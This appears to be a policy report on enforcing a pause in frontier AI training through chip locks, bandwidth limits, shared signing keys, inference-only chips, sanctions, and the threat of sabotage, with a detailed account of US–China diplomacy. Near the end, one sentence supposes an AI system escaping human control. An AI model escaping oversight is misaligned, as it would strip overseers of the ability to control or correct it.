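In 2026 the embedded design is still a proposal for future chips, but those chips would soon provide most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If every new chip had a lock and sales kept growing at that rate, locked chips would provide 60 per cent of all computing power after one year and 84 per cent after two. Chips without locks, equivalent to tens of millions of H100s, would still exist.

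With 30-day licences, a developer with 20,000 H100s could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after the regulator refused to renew, which is twenty times the MIRI threshold. Shorter licences would reduce that amount but make ordinary services more vulnerable to technical failures at the licensing office.

The danger of abuse is much greater than with location reporting. Whoever held the signing key could shut down a foreign country's hospitals or banks during a trade dispute. A thief who copied the key could license forbidden work, and a saboteur who destroyed it could stop every chip that depended on it. American allies might object almost as strongly as China would.

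### Limits on bandwidth

A third design slows the connections between groups of chips, which hampers large training runs but hardly affects ordinary use.

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. In ordinary training across several groups, they exchange roughly that much data after every update. Over a link carrying one gigabyte a second, each exchange would take more than half an hour, and the exchanges in a run of 100,000 updates would take over six years. An answer to a user's question is usually a few kilobytes, so the same link would barely slow a chatbot.

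This would need new hardware, or inspectors to check and seal the cables of existing data centres. Nvidia's H800 already had slower connections, but DeepSeek still trained a strong model on it. A limit meant to prevent training would have to be much lower. No such system is in general use.

Better algorithms could undermine the limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers trained small language models across eight groups that exchanged updates 500 times less often than usual. If that worked equally well for a trillion-weight model, the exchanges would take under five days instead of six years. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, could also weaken the limit, because much of its computation is inference, which the limit would allow.

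A fixed bandwidth limit is harder to abuse than an expiring licence because nobody can use it to switch off a data centre from abroad. It would mainly hurt scientists, since weather forecasting and other large simulations also need fast connections.

### Keys that several states share

Splitting the signing key, so that a licence was valid only if several parties signed, would partly solve the problem of who holds it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions this option. If a licence needed signatures from three of five governments, any three could keep a data centre running and any three could stop it by refusing to sign. If it needed signatures from both Washington and Beijing, either could stop it alone.

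Under the two-key version, the chips would stop when their licences expired if the two powers disagreed. This would avoid a weakness of MIRI's Executive Council, which lets a suspected site keep running while the two powers disagree. Nobody would have to prove a violation before the chips stopped, which would make the system very effective and very easy to misuse.

The mathematics is well established. At each of its two sites, the organisation that manages internet domain names already requires at least three of seven trusted people to take part before it can use the master key. But no AI chip on the market needs signatures from several governments, and the governments would first have to agree on which chips to include and how to replace a lost key.

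A government might also refuse to sign in order to win a concession on something unrelated, such as Taiwan. In a military crisis, it could shut down the other side's data centres as an opening attack. Scher and colleagues left remote switches out of the MIRI draft, and each government would probably want to exclude its military chips. Requiring more signatures to stop a data centre would reduce the risk of sabotage, but a country with enough allies among the signatories could then keep its own data centres running. The option looks most practical for a few large sites that states have agreed to share.

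### The hardwired pause

The October 2026 working paper on a "hardwired pause" proposes that factories move to making inference-only chips, so no switches or keys would be needed. It assumes that the United States and China both want a pause and that each can check that the other is keeping to it. Inspectors would register existing chips and, until the new ones had replaced them, verify that nobody was using them to train frontier models. Some training chips could remain at international research sites for work that scientists had declared.

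Some inference-only chips have an approved model's weights built into their circuits. Companies already make chips for specific models, but demand is limited because new models soon replace those models. Three of the paper's authors argue in Mint that a pause would make such chips more attractive. A chip that can load different models is harder to restrict to inference, since training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

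They claim that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Their case is strongest for new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) agrees that governments could halt production, because so few factories and suppliers are involved, and describes making frontier chips in a secret factory as currently infeasible.

Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to track than new production, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). If IFP's estimate is right, the world will have about 36 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. To replace that capacity, engineers would first have to design the new chips, which usually takes a few years, and factories would then need more than two years to make them at the 2026 rate of production.

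During that time the pause would depend on checking that training-capable chips were only doing inference. Fithian told Nautilus that the tools for this still need time to become reliable. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for at least one of three things: proof of what a chip did with over 95 per cent of its computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or recomputing outputs closely enough to leave almost no room for hidden data. Its author knows of no prototype that meets any of these.

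Fithian answers that cheating on a useful scale would be too big to hide. He points out that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, and ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. His argument is persuasive at the start of a pause. An Astra-sized run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 95,000 H100s for a year if they ran at 40 per cent of top speed. Epoch estimates that seven times that many chips have been smuggled, but somebody would have to gather enough of them in one place without being noticed.

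The number of H100s needed falls as algorithms improve. The table shows how many could train a model as capable as Astra in one year if the historical threefold annual gain continued, or if it slowed to half or a tenth of that pace.

| Pace of efficiency gains | After 5 years | After 10 years | When 1,000 H100s would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical (3 times a year) | 390 | 2 | 4 years |
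| Half (1.7 times a year) | 6,100 | 390 | 8 years |
| One-tenth (1.1 times a year) | 55,000 | 32,000 | 41 years |

Two chips could not hold the model in their memory, so that figure is not a serious forecast. But a hidden site with 1,000 chips is about the size that Scher and colleagues doubted investigators would find. If efficiency kept improving at its historical pace, such a site could match Astra after four years and, after about six, train a model that now needs ten times as much computation. Ten years would therefore require efficiency gains to slow to less than half their historical pace, or investigators to find much smaller sites.

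The table's first row is a reasonable guide to past gains, even though the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster, by 9 to 900 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes part of that fall to cheaper hardware, pricing and other changes. After adjusting for hardware, it finds that the gain from algorithms is close to the rate for training.

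Old chips wearing out would help very little. If 9 per cent failed every year, 39 per cent would still work after a decade, and one year of threefold efficiency gains would more than make up for the loss. Governments also cannot expect owners to give up old chips cheaply, since servers with A100s, a model more than five years old, have recently tripled in price. The planned replacement of training chips therefore has to include supervised destruction of the old ones.

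A separate economic model points to the same weakness. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a pause would remain in the interest of two rival countries if their computing power kept doubling every six months. In his example, a country that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that resumed two years later would need only 5.7 months. After 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months. Gan describes his numbers as illustrative.

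Ending the production of training chips would stop the hardware growth that drives that result. But threefold annual gains in efficiency would still double what existing chips could do every seven or eight months, almost as fast as in Gan's example. To last ten years, a hardwired pause would probably have to restrict research as well as chips.

The inference-only chips could make those restrictions harder to enforce, because they could run many AI systems that look for better training methods. Holliday says the chips could block any model that had not passed a safety standard. Either that standard would have to exclude models capable of advanced AI research, or somebody would have to monitor what users asked the models to do. Scher considers such monitoring but notes that it works only on chips inspectors can reach, and inference needs relatively few chips.

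## Whether other states would comply or retaliate

Chip bans and hardware locks can slow a country's AI work, but the chips it already owns would let it keep training for years. Sanctions would stop the work altogether only if they persuaded the government to abandon it, and researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about how often sanctions succeed in this. The target can also retaliate by punishing companies that obey the sanctions or withholding its own exports.

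### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of successful sanctions is by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, they examined 115 cases going back to the First World War. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. Sanctions succeeded by this measure in 40 cases, or 35 per cent.

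In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those forty cases and accepted five as successes. He argued that military force had settled eighteen, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were not economic sanctions as he defined them, and that three were too unclear to judge. His count puts the success rate across all the cases studied at under 5 per cent.

Elliott replied that Pape credited sanctions only when they worked alone, although governments usually combine them with other kinds of pressure. This is a fair criticism of his count, but if sanctions often need force behind them, an interlock is less of an alternative to force than its supporters hope.

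Success also depends on what the sanctioning states demand. In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues counted 22 successes in 43 attempts to win modest policy changes, but only 9 in 29 attempts to weaken a country's military potential. A government that sees frontier AI as a source of military power would probably treat a demand to stop training as an attempt to weaken its military potential.

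Larger datasets are little more encouraging. Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues published a dataset in 2020 of 729 sanctions from 1950 to 2016, and judged success partly by governments' own statements. The success rate rose until 1995 and then fell. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho found that targeted UN sanctions changed the target's behaviour about a tenth of the time. The sanctions constrained the target, for example by making weapons harder to buy, in a little over a quarter of episodes. Such constraint could be enough for a supplier club that only wanted to slow a developer down.

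These counts mostly leave out threats that worked, because a government that gives in to a threat never gets sanctioned. Nicholas Miller looked for such cases in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), using data on countries from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s Congress made it much more likely that a country seeking nuclear weapons would lose American aid. Miller found that states dependent on the United States then became less likely to start weapons programmes. The states that still started programmes were mostly isolated governments with little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them.

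South Korea is one of his examples. In the mid-1970s it planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. The United States threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor and warned of damage to the wider relationship, and South Korea dropped the purchase in 1976. But American troops were defending South Korea, so the threat involved much more than money. Nuclear suppliers were also tightening their rules in those years, so it is hard to say how much sanctions contributed to the decline in new programmes.

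If Miller is right, an interlock would have most of its effect before anyone imposed a sanction, by discouraging dependent countries from starting a frontier project. It would probably fail to stop the few that started one anyway.

### Iran and North Korea

Sanctions on Iran produced an agreement. The Security Council first imposed them in December 2006. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iran's oil, and American pressure on banks and importers roughly halved the country's oil exports. Iran still kept adding centrifuges, but it accepted temporary limits on its nuclear program in November 2013 and a full deal in 2015.

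Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and that month Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The United States was at war with Iran in 2026, and traffic through the Strait of Hormuz has fallen significantly since the war began, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

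North Korea lost much more trade but conceded less. After the Council banned most of its exports in 2016 and 2017, its recorded exports fell by about 86 per cent in one year. It tested five more nuclear devices after the first sanctions in 2006 and kept its weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads.

Iran and North Korea both had China as a customer. The US Treasury said in April 2026 that China accounted for about 90 per cent of Iran's petroleum exports, as CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* reports. China also accounts for nearly all of North Korea's recorded trade. AI sanctions that Beijing supported would be much harder to escape than the sanctions on either country. If China were the target, it could rely on its own economy, the world's second largest.

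Sanctions may also work too slowly. Almost seven years passed between the first UN sanctions on Iran and the temporary limits. If the computation needed for a given level of AI capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall about two-thousandfold over seven years. A model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra, which may have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, would then need about 6 × 10²³, which is below the ban threshold in the MIRI draft. A halt would presumably slow this progress, but it would have to slow it a great deal for sanctions to work in time.

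The European oil embargo took about seventeen months to produce the temporary limits, and even that is a long time in AI development. ChinaTalk puts China's lag behind the leading American developers at six to seven months. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year and perhaps eighteen months. If the lead is a year or less, a sanctioned Chinese developer that kept working while American developers paused could catch up before comparable sanctions worked.

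### When a threat deters

A government that weighs only costs and benefits will obey a training limit if the expected cost of cheating is greater than the gain. Let *p* be the chance that others detect the violation, *q* the chance that they then punish it, *C* the cost of the punishment and *G* the gain from cheating. Sanctions deter when

*p* × *q* × *C* > *G*.

The hypothetical figures below compare a middle power that imports its chips and cloud computing with a great power that has a large economy and its own chip industry.

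| Hypothetical figures | Dependent middle power | Great power |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a secret training run (*G*) | $20 billion | $500 billion |
| Chance of detection (*p*) | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of punishment after detection (*q*) | 80% | 30% |
| Cost of punishment (*C*) | $150 billion | $800 billion |
| Expected cost (*p* × *q* × *C*) | $72 billion | $144 billion |
| Does the threat deter? | Yes | No |

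The middle power has a lot to lose and expects others to act. The threat would deter it even if inspectors missed most violations, as long as the chance of detection stayed above 17 per cent.

Deterring the great power would require both better detection and more certain punishment. Certain detection alone would raise the expected cost only to $240 billion. If punishment were certain but detection stayed at 60 per cent, the cost would reach $480 billion, still slightly less than the gain. If detection and punishment were each 80 per cent likely, the expected cost would be $512 billion, just above the gain.

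The chance of punishment, *q*, is lower for the great power because sanctions against it would also hurt the states imposing them, which trade with it and may fear its retaliation. A treaty that made penalties automatic would raise *q* on paper, but each government would still have to decide whether to carry them out.

For the threat to work, a government must also believe that it will avoid sanctions if it complies. Suppose the middle power thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that others will sanction it even if it obeys, because of a false accusation or an unrelated quarrel. Cheating then raises its risk of sanctions only from 35 to 48 per cent. The added expected loss is 13 per cent of $150 billion, or $19.5 billion, which is less than the gain from cheating, so the threat no longer deters it. Iran's experience in 2018 gives other governments reason to worry about this. A clear condition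 for lifting sanctions therefore makes the threat more effective.

The gain from cheating also depends on what rivals are doing. Wagman points out that if Beijing restrained its developers but believed American laboratories were secretly advancing, it would have a strong reason to defect. Washington would too if the positions were reversed. Showing a government that its rival has stopped can therefore deter it as effectively as a heavier penalty.

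The formula is too simple in some ways. Nobody can reliably estimate the value of a lead in frontier AI, and a leader who thinks his country's survival depends on that lead may ignore any realistic economic cost. The formula also works only if punishment can outweigh a gain the violator already has. By the time sanctions begin, the training run may be over and the model ready to use.

### Laws against obeying foreign sanctions

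Governments can limit the harm from foreign sanctions by forbidding their companies to comply with them. The European Union did this in 1996, after the United States penalised foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the American laws on its list unless the European Commission permits it. Companies can also sue to recover losses those laws cause them.

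In 2018 the EU extended the list to the Iran sanctions that Trump was restoring. Telekom Deutschland, a German telephone company, then cancelled its contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued, and the European Court of Justice interpreted the statute in December 2021.

The court held that the ban on complying applies even if no American official has ordered a company to do anything. A company can normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it acted because of the American sanctions, it must prove it had another reason. A national court can cancel the termination, though it must consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses and whether it had asked the Commission for an exemption.

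The statute did little to keep European companies in Iran. Total left a large gas project in 2018, and many other European companies left too. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to handle trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023. If the United States sanctioned AI developers against the EU's wishes, the Commission could add the American law to its list, but most European banks would probably still comply with the sanctions.

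China has a tougher system and has begun to use it. Since 2021 its Commerce Ministry has been able to forbid compliance with foreign measures it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of the same year lets Chinese companies sue those who harm them by carrying out foreign sanctions. On 2 May 2026 the ministry issued its first blocking order, against American sanctions on five refineries accused of buying Iranian oil.

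Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order binds Chinese companies and citizens, foreign nationals in China, and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, whatever their head offices tell them. The ministry can fine those who disobey, but can also grant exemptions.

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio answered, "If you don't comply with sanctions, you will face secondary sanctions." China's foreign ministry said it would protect its companies, according to Global Times' *FM spokesperson responds to Rubio's threat to impose secondary sanctions* (2026). After visiting Beijing that month, Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the refineries, according to media reports cited in Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

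### A bank with two sets of orders

Suppose the United States blacklists a developer in Shenzhen for an unauthorised training run, and Beijing issues a blocking order to protect it. A Singaporean bank with a branch in Shanghai has issued a letter of credit, a promise to pay, for a deal between the developer and another company. That company has met the conditions and asks the bank for its money.

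If the bank pays in dollars through New York, it risks penalties for causing an American bank to break the sanctions. If it pays in yuan, it avoids New York but may still face secondary sanctions. If it refuses to pay, a Chinese company that loses money can sue in a Chinese court, which could enforce a judgment against the Shanghai branch.

Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) cites a Singaporean bank's refusal to honour a letter of credit as an example of conduct that China's May order might cover. This reading seems broader than Debevoise's, so a bank cannot be sure whether the order applies outside China. Stephenson Harwood expects international banks to comply with U.S. sanctions more often than other companies do, because so much of their business passes through the American financial system.

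Chinese courts are already considering similar disputes. In 2023 the state-controlled company Haiyue sent about $40 million through two American banks to pay for oil, but the transfers never arrived. The Treasury blacklisted the intended recipient in February 2024, and the banks later told Haiyue that the money had gone to OFAC or that they had frozen it on OFAC's instructions. Early in 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries for the full amount plus interest. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, which Morrison Foerster describes as still pending.

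In an earlier dispute, a European company stopped paying a Chinese supplier after a US sanctions listing, and the supplier sued in China. According to Stephenson Harwood, the case was resolved only after the company obtained an OFAC licence and paid. States running an interlock could issue such licences in advance for existing debts and essential services, so that many companies would not have to choose between breaching sanctions and being sued in China. Licensing new chips in the same way would weaken the sanctions.

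China's newest rules could also make violations harder to find. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations to counter foreign claims of jurisdiction that it considers improper, and others that restrict investigations of Chinese supply chains. The Justice Ministry first used the jurisdiction rules on 15 May, when it forbade cooperation with an EU inquiry into subsidies for Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. The European Commission had reportedly demanded records from Chinese banks before the ban.

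An AI inspectorate would need similar records to trace chips and payments. A Chinese server dealer that answered its questions might break Chinese law. China would therefore have to exempt the inspectorate from these rules when joining a treaty. Without that exemption, its promise to admit inspectors would be much less useful.

### Rare earths and the Dutch chip company

China can also retaliate by withholding materials that other countries need, such as rare earths. These metals are used in strong magnets, lasers and electronics, including parts of chipmaking machines. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

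In December 2024, after President Biden tightened the controls on chips, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025, during the dispute over Trump's tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. That October it announced controls on five more and on some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. The rules on foreign products resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Officials would also have reviewed, case by case, exports for making advanced chips.

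China's October controls came less than two weeks after BIS extended its Entity List to companies half-owned by listed parties. Within about six weeks of that rule, the United States had agreed to suspend it and China had suspended its controls. This is the most worrying episode of the trade war for an interlock, because China made the United States suspend an export restriction far faster than sanctions usually change a target's policy.

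The truce has not removed the threat. On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of its October controls only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The American ownership rule is due to return at the same time. China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony remains suspended until 27 January, but China still requires licences and forbids exports to American military users, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China's April 2025 licensing rules also remain in force. At the September summit, the White House was still trying to restore rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels".

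Smaller countries such as the Netherlands, whose lithography machines make it essential to any chip ban, face the same danger. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there, because he feared it would move production abroad. Four days later China stopped Nexperia's Chinese factory from exporting certain components, and European carmakers began worrying about their supplies. The minister suspended his order in November, citing progress in talks with Beijing.

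In May 2026 Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, sued Nexperia and its executives in China for about $1.2 billion under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Nexperia makes fairly simple chips, but carmakers could not quickly replace them. A Dutch government that joined AI sanctions on China would have to expect similar treatment. Other members could weaken the threat by agreeing beforehand to share stockpiles and losses.

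Retaliation also hurts China, because whenever it cuts off supplies, its customers have a reason to open mines and factories elsewhere, just as chip controls encourage China to develop its own chip industry. But new refineries take years to build, so China will probably still have this leverage when most proposals would begin a halt.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China objects to the legal basis of most sanctions an interlock might use. Xinhua's *China opposes "secondary sanctions," urges U.S. to maintain stable trade ties* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China's Commerce Ministry repeated the country's opposition to sanctions without UN authorisation and to secondary sanctions on third countries. The ministry was responding to an American law, signed the day before, that allows tariffs of up to 100 per cent on certain countries that buy Russian oil or gas. The law shows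 how Congress could give a president the tariff power that IEEPA does not.

A week later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, as well as a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other.

Trump ruled out a slowdown on the day the two governments announced the results. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. He also said he did not want to open up American technology to China, which an agreement with inspections would require to some extent.

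On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described a more practical agenda. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep people in control of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared test methods could eventually help both governments recognise a dangerous model, but wouldn't oblige either to stop building one.

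Six days later the US Commerce Department published new limits on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Bessent's department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The same American officials are therefore managing both the AI talks and the chip restrictions. This could help them trade one for the other, but so far they have kept the two separate.

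Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention the chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way to notify each other of incidents. The White House had described this channel in stronger terms in September.

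Trump's own position was unclear that day. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that he told other leaders AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it. Mint cites a Fox News report from the same day in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, though he may have meant national rules in each country. Bessent said afterwards that the competition for the lead in AI would not affect the agreement on human involvement in military decisions.

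Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on training. As long as American developers can train as much as they like, China has little reason to stop, and American sanctions on a Chinese developer for training would look like an attempt to protect a commercial lead. China has called for human control, which is compatible with a mutual halt, but it has not publicly offered one. If an AI system escaped, the incident channel could still let one government explain what had happened before the other mistook the escape for a deliberate attack.

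### The argument over the nuclear treaty

Supporters of an AI agreement often point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the writer Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI version of it. The Washington Free Beacon replies that the treaty failed to meet its own goal, because five countries had nuclear weapons when it came into force and four more have acquired them since. In its view, American power was the main reason the weapons did not spread further. Allies such as Japan and South Korea went without the bomb because the United States promised to defend them, and many South Koreans now want their own because they are less sure of that promise.

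The count of four slightly overstates the treaty's failures. Most historians think Israel had a usable weapon by 1967, before the treaty opened for signature. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, so the treaty did not bind them. North Korea is the only country to have joined, announced its withdrawal and tested a weapon. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and then joined in 1991.

A 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting statistically for the fact that countries with no interest in them were more likely to join. This is better evidence than the comparison that the treaty's defenders make between predictions and outcomes. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. That difference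 proves little by itself, because Kennedy may simply have been wrong.

The two readings conflict less than either side suggests. Alliances and American threats gave countries reasons not to build nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them show their neighbours that they weren't building any. South Korea had already promised to join the treaty when its dispute with Washington over the French plant began, and it ratified in 1975.

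But the comparison gives limited support to an AI halt. The treaty let the five strongest powers keep their weapons and asked everyone else to go without, while a halt on frontier training would ask the most from the United States and China. The Free Beacon also doubts that Washington could offer other countries a guarantee in return, as it did with its nuclear umbrella. Washington could offer access to existing models and help against cyberattacks, though the sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June gives allies reason to doubt that such access would last.

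### Sabotage when sanctions fail

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tried to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying, then corrupt a training run with a cyberattack, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. The three call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that fear of sabotage would discourage states from trying.

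The great power in the table shows why sabotage appeals. Sanctions could not deter that state because other countries were unlikely to impose them and because they would come after it had the model. One determined state can carry out sabotage alone, before the training run is finished. The threat of sabotage could also bring a rival to negotiate.

Sabotage has a mixed record against nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam Hussein then began a larger and more secret effort to build a weapon.

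An AI project would be harder to judge from outside than a reactor. A rival would have to decide how much training was too much, perhaps from incomplete intelligence and within a few weeks. It might attack an ordinary commercial data centre by mistake. The threat of attack would also encourage developers to hide their chips, scatter them or put them in bunkers, which would make inspections less reliable.

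A cyberattack could do more damage than intended if it spread to a power grid or hospital network. The victim state would probably respond in kind, and might not wait to learn whether the attack was a warning or the start of a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree beforehand on which responses are acceptable and to build large data centres away from cities. These steps would reduce the danger, but a missile strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would still be an attack on the territory of a nuclear-armed state.
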